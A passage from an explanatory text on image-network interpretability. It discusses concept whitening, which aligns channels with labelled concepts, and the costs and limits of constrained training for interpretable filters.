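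### Axes aligned with labelled concepts

None of these methods lets the researcher choose what a filter will detect. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a module that does, using a set of example images for each chosen concept. The module replaces a batch normalization layer. It first whitens the responses, giving every channel an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and removing any correlation between channels. It then rotates the responses so that the examples of the first concept have the highest possible average on the first channel, those of the second concept on the second channel, and so on. The responses stay whitened after the rotation.

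In the earlier example, the patterns were mixed even though there were enough channels, with (0.71, 0.71) for heads and (0.71, −0.71) for wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees gives each of those patterns its own channel. In superposition, three patterns in two channels will still share channels after any rotation, unless the rest of the network learns to represent them differently.

In four networks trained on 365 scene classes, the module changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points after one more pass over the training data. But Chen and colleagues aligned only three concepts in each of these runs, so nearly all the channels had no assigned concept. They also tested how reliably a channel ranks images of its concept above images of 79 other concepts. This test is more demanding than looking at the strongest responses because it counts every image of the concept. Aligned channels generally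 did better on it than the best single filter of an ordinary network.

A channel labeled with a concept can still detect something simpler. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the images that most strongly activated the "airplane" channel showed white or grey objects on a blue background. An early layer can't represent airplanes, so the rotation picks out the closest feature that the layer does represent. They also warn that requiring channels to be uncorrelated may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as airplanes and sky. They propose grouping channels so that those within a group can correlate with each other but not with channels in other groups.

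### Costs beyond accuracy

The one-peak loss treats repetition as a sign of texture. A filter that responds to all four legs of a horse and nothing else satisfies the full-range claim, but the loss penalises it and the mask removes its responses to legs far from the strongest response. Zhang and colleagues argue that two eyes can have separate filters because their surroundings are mirror images. Separate filters are harder to imagine for the wheels of a lorry or the windows of a building. The longer study adds that the method assumes one object per photograph and doesn't suit textures, which limits its use for describing scenes.

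*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) suggests that a constraint can organise a network without making its neurons purer. The study used image transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes and leaves CNNs to future work. It measured purity using those classes as the concepts, so it may have missed neurons that became purer detectors of textures or parts.

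Constrained training also produces a different network. A constrained VGG-16 may have a filter that responds only to cats' heads, but this doesn't show that the ordinary VGG-16 has one, or that it recognises cats by their heads. Someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use will learn more by splitting its filters after training.
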